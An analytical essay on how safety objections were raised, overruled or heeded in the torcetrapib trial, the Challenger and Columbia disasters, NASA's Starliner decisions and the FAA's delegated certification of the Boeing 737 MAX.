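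### Pfizer drops torcetrapib in a day

Pfizer hoped torcetrapib would prevent heart attacks by raising "good" cholesterol. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 high-risk patients took either torcetrapib with Lipitor, Pfizer's best-selling cholesterol drug, or Lipitor alone. The monitoring committee received new results every month. Pfizer published a statement in which the trial's chairman said that only the committee had access to the unblinded safety data.

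In early November 2006, the committee told Pfizer that it saw no reason to stop the trial, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). A month later it recommended ending the trial because 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) estimates that torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58%, with a P value of 0.006, which would cross the lung trial's 1% boundary.

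A committee can change its mind this quickly without having been careless. Suppose a month earlier there had been 70 deaths with torcetrapib and 48 without it. The P value would have been about 4%, low enough to worry a committee that had looked at the data many times, but not low enough to cross a 1% boundary. Fifteen more deaths, 12 of them in the torcetrapib group, would then have brought it below 1%.

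*End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) describes what happened next. The monitors called on Friday evening, 1 December, after concluding that the figures could no longer turn in torcetrapib's favour. Pfizer's chief scientist heard at seven the next morning and telephoned the chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler. By eight, the company's leaders were on a conference call, and less than three hours later they decided to stop the trial. Pfizer told the FDA at four in the afternoon, as Patient Care Online reported, and announced shortly after nine that evening that it had abandoned the drug.

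Two days before the decision, Kindler told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important new heart treatments in decades. Berenson puts Pfizer's loss at nearly $1 billion, while The Spokesman-Review puts the drug's development cost at about $800 million. The company had been counting on several billion dollars a year in sales to replace revenue from older drugs that were losing their patents.

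Some people asked whether the committee had waited too long, since 31 more patients had died on torcetrapib. PharmaTimes' *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (2007) reports that two cardiologists, Jensen and Hampton, argued that the committee was right to continue until it could show harm with reasonable confidence. Stopping on weaker evidence might have denied many future patients a useful drug. But earlier trials had already shown that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, and a committee that waits for deaths to cross a boundary may give too little weight to such warnings.

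Without the trial, doctors might never have noticed the danger. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports an increase in deaths of 0.4 percentage points over a typical follow-up of about 18 months, or roughly one extra death for every 250 patients. These patients were already likely to have heart attacks, so a doctor whose patient died would have had little reason to blame the drug.

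### Why advice worked where legal authority did not

The blinding gave ILLUMINATE's committee an unusual advantage. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that executives with as much at stake as Pfizer's would investigate for themselves, but the trial's rules prevented this, so only the committee knew the results. Pfizer could have demanded the data on Saturday morning and disputed them, but it had no analysis of its own ready, and no manager had spent months explaining away bad figures.

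Managers at Cidra could see what the factory was producing without a committee. They could judge for themselves whether a split tablet mattered, and they had shipments to deliver while they decided. The quality staff worked for the same company and had to face the same colleagues over the next batch. Pfizer had hired ILLUMINATE's monitors from outside the company, but it could not end their careers.

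Pfizer would also have found it very difficult to ignore the recommendation quietly. The trial had a steering committee of outside doctors and more than 100 investigators on three continents, who would have been giving patients a drug that independent experts had linked to extra deaths. Managers in a factory can ignore a quality manager's warning without any outsider knowing, unless she reports it herself.

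Stopping was also in Pfizer's own interest. The company could not recover the money it had spent, and the FDA was unlikely to approve a drug that killed more patients than it saved. Stopping before the launch also spared Pfizer lawsuits like those Merck was facing. At Cidra, every rejected batch meant a lost sale, while weak or split tablets harmed patients who would probably never trace the harm to the factory.

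ILLUMINATE shows that advice can end a very expensive project, but it is weaker evidence that a veto can withstand a company's resistance, because Pfizer did not resist the advice. VIGOR came closer to a hard test, because the drug was already on sale and the evidence was open to argument. But the committee never recommended stopping the trial, so Merck never had to decide whether to overrule it.

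The stopping boundary is probably not the main reason for the difference either. Drug factories have boundaries too, since every drug has a specification for its strength and purity, and the US government contended that GSK had sold batches that fell materially short of theirs. The standard at Cidra was clear and existed before the dispute, but the quality staff had no way to make the company obey it.

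## Why were engineers overruled before Challenger and Columbia, and what did NASA change?

Unlike GSK's quality staff, the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger had a customer who would not go ahead without their company's consent. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. A senior NASA engineer replied that he was appalled by the advice but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

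### The night before the launch

Each booster was built in sections, and two rubber O-rings, a main ring and a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. At ignition, the pressure opened a small gap in the joint, which the rings had to fill within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills the gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He thought a ring was likely to seal in the first 170 thousandths of a second and much less likely to do so after that. In a 1985 memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he warned that Thiokol could lose a flight and the launch pad with it unless it put a dedicated team on the problem.

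The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening before the launch from testimony. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had the worst leak of soot past a main ring. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told his colleagues in Utah that whether to launch should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one.

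At 8:45 pm the engineers in Utah began presenting their charts by telephone to NASA staff in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, concluded that NASA should not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either.

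George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, then said he was appalled. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. (He later complained that people quoted the April remark out of context.)

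Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on arguing. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading them. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

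The managers had some technical grounds. Mason testified that Thiokol had once cut large pieces out of O-rings and found that they still sealed, so the main ring could survive about three times the worst erosion seen so far. They also expected the backup ring to hold. But none of this was new information about how the rings behaved in the cold, which was the engineers' concern.

### Proving that it would fail

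Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. That evening, one of Boisjoly's colleagues said, the engineers had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe. Lund also told the commission that the roles had switched, which he realised only days later. Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly, he said, but this time "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

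Nobody could have proved before the Challenger launch that a particular seal would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the seals in five of the shuttle's six joints of this type did not fail that day. If the cold gave each joint a one-in-six chance of failing, any particular joint would probably hold, but the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. An engineer who had to prove that a particular seal would fail would then lose the argument, even though the flight would be more likely than not to end in disaster.

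The engineers also had better evidence than they used. When NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Much of the argument focused on two flights that had leaked soot, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. This comparison left out the flights with no damage. All four earlier flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had suffered some damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. That would have been a strong reason to make Marshall show that the seals wouldn't fail at 26°F, even though it didn't prove that they would.

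### The officials who never heard

At about 11:30 pm Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and told him that rough seas might delay the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director added that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. His answer may reflect hindsight, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that the decision makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

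Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and changed the company's recommendation. NASA's procedures required managers to report critical problems upwards, but after the change there was, on paper, no problem to report. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his own level, and Marshall did not tell the officials above it about the engineers' objection.

### A customer Thiokol wanted to keep

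The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol, the only supplier of the shuttle's booster motors, was negotiating its next large order while NASA considered a second supplier. Refusing to approve the launch could therefore have consequences for Thiokol far beyond a one-day delay, particularly if a 53°F limit then grounded the shuttle for much of the winter.

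Mason denied that Marshall's comments had influenced him much. The commission inferred the managers' motive from what they did and when, and no document records them weighing the contract against the risk. A failed booster would also have been terrible for Thiokol's business, but that loss was only a possibility, while the managers were already hearing Marshall's displeasure over the telephone.

### A gamble or a habit?

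The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the Challenger disaster by what she called the normalization of deviance. A group sees that its equipment is not behaving as the design predicted, studies the evidence, decides that the risk is acceptable, and flies. When nothing terrible happens, the group uses the departure it has just accepted as the standard for judging the next one. Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* came out on the tenth anniversary of the accident, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. In it she rejected the simplest explanation, that managers knew the danger and gambled with the crew's lives to protect a schedule and a contract.

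Vaughan used "deviance" to mean a group's departure from its own original standard, though many readers take it to mean knowingly breaking the rules. Outsiders can see the departure afterwards, but the people involved believe they are following proper procedure, and for the most part they are.

The history of the O-rings fits her account well. The designers had not expected hot gas to erode them at all. Aldrich told the commission that one flight readiness review had put figures on the erosion. The only technical data in a review in early 1985 was a reference to that earlier flight, and later reviews included only a note that there had been another instance and that it was not of concern. The booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly tracking system. After a main seal failed on a flight in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches, then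 waived it six times in a row.

Boisjoly himself had accepted some erosion in warm weather. He testified that tests of how the rings sealed in the first moments were his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal circumstances. Hardy also refused to launch if Thiokol objected, which suggests he was not determined to gamble.

Vaughan's account is less convincing about Thiokol's half-hour off the line. The forecast was far colder than any previous shuttle launch, and the engineers said so repeatedly. Habit can explain why Marshall saw the danger as small by January 1986. But Thiokol's managers had agreed with their engineers an hour earlier, and pressure from a customer better explains why they stopped. The two accounts call for different remedies. A firm can replace a manager who gambles recklessly, but if the cause is habit, even an honest successor will inherit it.

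### Columbia and the missing pictures

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and replaced many of its managers, but a very similar failure later occurred with a different part. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights and caused only repairable damage, so shuttle managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

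The engineers assessing the strike could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing. NASA staff tried three times to get the US military to photograph Columbia in orbit, but got no pictures. Managers had one request cancelled after it had reached the military, partly because nobody had established a formal requirement for the images. The engineers had to show serious damage before they could get the pictures they needed to prove it. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

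Taking the photographs would have cost little compared with postponing a launch, so the cost of stopping cannot explain the refusal. Vaughan's account can explain it, because people who already think they know that foam is harmless see no reason to look. Perhaps the best evidence for her account is that the problem recurred under new managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety organisation was weak. It relied on the shuttle programme for money and people and could not do its own detailed analyses. The board had expected a vigorous organisation, unlike the "silent safety" system of 1986, which had lacked resources, staff, independence and authority.

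The shuttle managers were short of resources too. Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that the board found NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's view that the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters had set the accident in motion by straining resources and schedules. Some of the pressure on the veto holders therefore came from people who probably didn't know about the foam.

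### An engineering authority outside the programme

The board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's specifications and any waiver of them, according to Spaceflight Now's summary. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," a board member, Stephen Turcotte, told Warwick. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint, and his project could not have decided for itself that erosion was unremarkable.

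The authority was to have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost, as Spaceflight Now also reported. The board wanted the safety office to have its own funding and direct control over all the shuttle's safety staff. One of its models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It also asked NASA to report its progress to Congress every year as part of the budget process (Columbia Accident Investigation Board), which would let outsiders see whether NASA was quietly underfunding the new body.

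NASA eventually gave this authority to engineers, safety officers and medical officers whose funding does not come from the programmes they check. Before a programme can take a significant residual risk with a crew, its manager must formally accept the risk, these technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable, and the crew must consent. Anyone who disagrees can file a formal dissent, which moves up one level at a time and can reach NASA's administrator.

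Thiokol's objection never reached the top of NASA, but a dissent can now get to the administrator without going through the manager who rejected it. However, the administrator is also responsible for the budget and the schedule, and NASA's technical authorities can block a programme manager but not the administrator.

### The administrator says go

That limit became visible in 2006, before STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia. On the first, the fuel tank had again shed a large piece of foam. NASA removed that section of insulation but left other foam in place, including small ramps that kept ice from forming on the tank's brackets. At the flight readiness review in June, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recorded "no-go" because foam from these ramps could destroy the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway.

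Griffin argued that the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew. Astronauts could now inspect the shuttle in orbit, and if they found serious damage, they could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue flight. He also worried that a delay would squeeze the remaining flights into less time before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, creating the schedule pressure NASA was trying to avoid. Scolese and O'Connor kept their "no-go" on the record but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew could shelter on the station. The shuttle Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

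The safe landing is poor evidence that Griffin was right, but the process is easier to judge. In 1986 the officials in charge never learned of the objection, whereas Griffin had it in writing from his two most senior specialists and had to give his reasons in public. The veto holders did not stop the launch, but because they objected, Griffin could not go ahead without explaining what would happen to the crew if they were right. Their objection would have been much harder to overrule if the crew had had no refuge, and nobody knows whether Griffin would still have overruled it.

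### Starliner comes home empty

In 2024, the people who wanted to stop prevailed. In June, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and for a while the capsule could not move forward. It docked after four of the thrusters recovered. Ground tests suggested that a Teflon part had swelled in the heat and blocked the fuel, but engineers could not determine how much use the thrusters would withstand on the return flight.

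This time uncertainty about the hardware was enough to keep the crew off the capsule. On 24 August NASA decided to bring it back empty, a decision officials called unanimous, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). Three weeks earlier, Boeing had said it was confident in the spacecraft. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he had been very focused on combating "organizational silence", and that at an earlier meeting most people had wanted more data before deciding.

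The empty capsule landed safely, but one of its own thrusters failed on the way down, leaving a single backup for that direction of control. NASA's later investigation found that losing the backup too would have killed a crew.

NASA also had an easier choice than it did in 1986. SpaceX's Crew Dragon could bring the astronauts home, although NASA had to take two other people off the next flight to make room, and Wilmore and Williams did not return until March 2025. NASA did not need Boeing's agreement, and Boeing, which had already written off $1.6 billion on Starliner, bore much of the financial damage. The decision shows that NASA could refuse a contractor when it had a good alternative, which is easier than refusing when the only alternative is to stop flying.

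The investigation NASA released in February 2026 is much less flattering. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators drew on 66 interviews for their account of the organisation, and some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Lund had made the same complaint almost 40 years earlier. One person said that arguing the opposing side felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Scientific American adds that staff were overwhelmed by frequent meetings and had concerns about the transparency of the data.

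The more serious failure came before the launch, when NASA accepted the risk of thruster problems without resolving them. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier test flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat. Investigators said that by accepting the risk, NASA mischaracterised how severe the problem was. Aerospace America reported that NASA's desire to have two companies that could carry its astronauts at times overrode technical concerns, and NASA admitted that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

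Schedule pressure persisted because the launch date kept slipping a little at a time. The programme was within six months of a planned launch for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public (2026)). A reviewer who expects a launch in a few months has little reason to ask for a year of tests, even if the launch turns out to be three years away.

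NASA's technical authority kept the formal right to refuse throughout, but much of the knowledge it needed to use that right stayed at Boeing. NASA had bought Starliner flights largely as a service at a fixed price and took a hands-off approach to the design. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, as saying that this "services contract" mentality was sometimes at odds with NASA's own responsibility for the crew's safety.

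The panel also criticised NASA for not declaring a mishap, its formal term for a serious accident or failure, while the capsule was in orbit. A declaration would have clarified who had authority over the return. Without it, staff at NASA and Boeing were unsure who was responsible for the risk. NASA did not declare a mishap until February 2026, when it chose the most serious type. The panel wants a rule that leaves managers no discretion over when to declare one.

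Early accounts of NASA's handling of the disagreement were too generous. In September 2024 the manager of the crew programme said that he would not call it "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". In early 2025 the safety panel commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. It took a formal investigation with dozens of interviews to find out what dissent had been like, and people told the investigators that there had been yelling.

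### Fewer people to object

According to the safety panel's latest report, a technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards across programmes, adequate resources, and lasting support from leaders. The panel fears that budget uncertainty, staff departures and leadership changes are weakening NASA's ability to oversee its contractors (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026)).

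NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, or 22% of its workforce, including engineers and safety specialists. Space Explored's *NASA can build what's next but replacing decades of experience is harder* (2026) reports that the cuts affected 25 of NASA's 36 largest projects, in many cases leaving fewer experienced people to review technical decisions. Separate funding protects the authority from the programmes it checks, but a cut to the whole agency can still leave its engineers with too many designs to check.

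NASA has started to respond by resuming hiring and recruiting technical staff for two-year terms, according to NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon*. The agency also says it is converting contractors' jobs into civil service ones. New staff can fill the posts fairly quickly, but they will need years to learn which of a contractor's assurances to doubt. There is also turnover at the top, where the astronaut Christina Koch became acting deputy chief engineer on 1 November 2026 after her predecessor retired (Dodson (2026), in *NASA Names Astronaut Christina Koch Acting Deputy Chief Engineer*).

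It is harder to tell whether NASA's remaining engineers feel free to object. In January 2025 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that open retaliation for raising a safety concern was "exceedingly unlikely" and that it had heard of no such case. A later Senate Commerce Committee document attacking the administration's budget cuts describes a "culture of fear" and cites whistleblowers who expect an astronaut to die within a few years. Its anonymous sources and political purpose are reasons for caution, but most of the cuts came after the panel wrote, so both descriptions could have been accurate when they appeared.

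## What happened when Boeing employees approved Boeing aircraft for the regulator?

NASA funds its technical authorities separately from the programmes they check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, instead lets Boeing employees approve much of a new airliner's design on the government's behalf. These employees did most of the approval work on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

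### How a finding of compliance works

Regulators call this arrangement delegated certification. The steps below follow *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

1. The FAA authorises a company to act for it.
2. The company sets up a unit of employees who will make decisions for the FAA. Boeing appoints, manages and pays about 1,500 of these unit members.
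3. The FAA chooses which approval tasks to hand over. It is supposed to delegate designs that are well understood or low in risk, and to stay directly involved with anything new or critical to safety.
4. The company's engineers test and analyse the design to show that it meets each safety rule.
5. A unit member examines this evidence and decides, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complies. This decision is the finding of compliance.
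6. The FAA reviews the riskier parts of the unit's work and issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can let the company issue.

On paper, Boeing bears the burden of proof, because the FAA cannot certify a design until somebody finds that it complies. A unit member who isn't satisfied can withhold that finding. But Boeing pays and supervises the unit member, who may also do ordinary engineering work for the company.

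Before the FAA brought in the current system between 2005 and 2009, it appointed individual engineers itself, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing chose the unit members, and its managers and advisers passed the members' questions to the FAA. This spared the FAA's specialists many enquiries, but an international review of the MAX's certification found that it kept unit members from raising concerns freely.

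A Boeing engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought this check no longer existed. It may not have been very strong, since the FAA seldom removed anyone, and one removal under the old system took more than three years.

### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has too few staff to do all this work itself. In 2019 its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 people, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 unit members. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing model. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than anyone else, and regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason.

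Defenders of delegation also point to the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, even though manufacturers were approving most of their own work. In 2018, four US manufacturers did about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. This is a serious argument, but a bad approval system would be slow to show up in the record, because many of the aircraft flying in those years were designed before it existed. The figure for US airlines also excludes the Indonesian crash, which involved a foreign airline.

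The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the work went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The documents that the FAA first kept and later delegated to Boeing included safety assessments related to the software that contributed to both crashes.

### A discount of a million dollars per aircraft

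Boeing based the MAX on the existing 737 and designed it to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to discount each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this customer alone.

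The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing rewarded Teal with stock options after the first flight for keeping to schedule. Under the theory of racing firms, competition does not necessarily make a company abandon its checks, but in this case a contract attached a price to a specific safety decision by the regulator.

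The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up, which could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

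In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this condition within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee that it had no record of sharing them with the FAA and had not been required to.

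In 2013 Boeing employees warned that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which older 737s already had. A unit member agreed to this.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

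Boeing denied hiding MCAS. Its lawyers told the committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had said it was new. The FAA knew that MCAS existed and has described it as part of the speed trim system. But the international reviewers found that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned from Boeing's certification documents about MCAS's sensor inputs or the limits on what it could do. Boeing could therefore disclose that the system existed without giving the regulator enough information to judge it.

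In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted in the deferred prosecution agreement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about when MCAS could operate. Prosecutors wrote that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

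The prosecutors' account is much narrower than that of the House investigators, who blamed Boeing's management and the whole system of oversight. It also shows that delegation was not the only problem, because the FAA had kept the decision about pilot training for itself and still made it without knowing what MCAS could do.

### What employees objected to and what the FAA never heard

The table uses the House investigators' findings to separate what people at Boeing questioned from what reached the regulator.

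| What Boeing employees knew | What happened inside Boeing | What reached the FAA before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS (2012) | At least four unit members knew | No evidence that anyone reported it |
| MCAS might be vulnerable to a single faulty sensor (2015) | A unit member asked about it, but Boeing kept the design | The unit member's concern did not |
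| MCAS could activate repeatedly (2016) | A unit member raised it after a test flight, and colleagues discounted it | The unit member's concern did not |
| MCAS now had more power at low speeds (2016) | Two senior managers approved the redesign | FAA test pilots knew, but the training and Boeing oversight offices did not |
| A warning that the sensors disagreed did not work on most aircraft (2017) | A unit member agreed to delay the fix until 2020 | Boeing did not report it |

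The objections of 2015 and 2016 identified dangers that later contributed to both crashes. Boeing reviewed the concern about repeated activation, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The unit member did not take the concern to the FAA, and no rule required him to. A unit member's authority is to decide whether a design complies with the rules, so he has little power to stop one that seems dangerous but breaks none of them.

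The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash.

The unit member who accepted a three-year delay in fixing the faulty warning, however, had a rule to rely on and did not use it. The warning was not critical to safety, but it was part of the approved design, so the FAA later said that it had to work on every aircraft Boeing delivered. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working warning.

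Some people with authority inside Boeing were poorly informed too. Teal told the investigators that when he approved the MCAS redesign, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. A unit member had asked about the sensor three months earlier. Teal said he relied on the engineers' advice, although none of them reported to him. The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign, but the agency's offices failed to pass information to each other.

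### How much pressure did unit members feel?

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its unit members about pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House investigators. Of more than 520 who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and four in five of those had perceived it more than once. 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA.

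People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer the survey, so 39% could be too high for the whole unit. But roughly 200 people reported pressure, so if the unit had about 1,500 members then, as it did a few years later, at least 13% of them had felt it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision.

Asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Knowing how to report it is of limited use to someone who fears the consequences. Muilenburg acknowledged that the company felt competitive pressure every day but said it never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained managers in how to treat unit members and that the FAA had audited its response.

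Unit members could not be sure of support from the FAA either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey, 56% of the certification staff who responded thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee said dealing with Boeing felt like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff surveyed responded.

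Boeing may even have influenced the simulator tests that the FAA used after the crashes to decide whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff, who began investigating after whistleblowers came forward, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the tests.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command, including how the system can fail. It also bars the FAA from delegating the decision on whether a critical design feature complies with regulations until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to explain MCAS properly, and the FAA would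 have had to ask whether pilots could respond in four seconds.

Congress also tried to protect the people who make the findings. The FAA must now approve the unit members a manufacturer selects, and those members have a right to contact the agency directly. Supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines. But the law defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, or as other duties that conflict with a member's role. A tight schedule can put pressure on a unit member without anyone making a threat.

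The regulator also needed people to use these powers. Early in 2021, Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General had found the FAA short of engineers and still lacking thorough oversight of Boeing's unit. The office acknowledged that the FAA had taken steps to address undue pressure, but doubted that its oversight could identify the next serious danger. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

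The FAA (2026) certified a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The agency carried out or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and warnings to pilots. Delegating less to Boeing added time, but the review also took longer because Boeing had to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat.

The 2020 law also created an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture and the unit that approved its aircraft for the FAA. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the unit's management. Boeing also could no longer choose unit members without the FAA's approval. But the panel found that some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. It also found a gap between what senior managers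 said about safety and what other employees experienced.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, another MAX had a serious accident. A plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The aircraft landed safely. Reuters' *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says* reports that it was missing four key bolts.

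The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found in 2025 that Boeing workers had opened the panel, known as a door plug, to repair nearby rivets and had closed it without the bolts. They had not made the required record of its removal, so nobody knew to inspect it afterwards. The board blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA's oversight had been ineffective.

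This was a bypass, and more independent unit members might not have prevented it. According to the FAA (2026), the agency stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. The FAA itself therefore gave the final approval for this aircraft, which Boeing delivered in late 2023. Its inspectors were independent of Boeing, but they had no record that anyone had opened the door plug.

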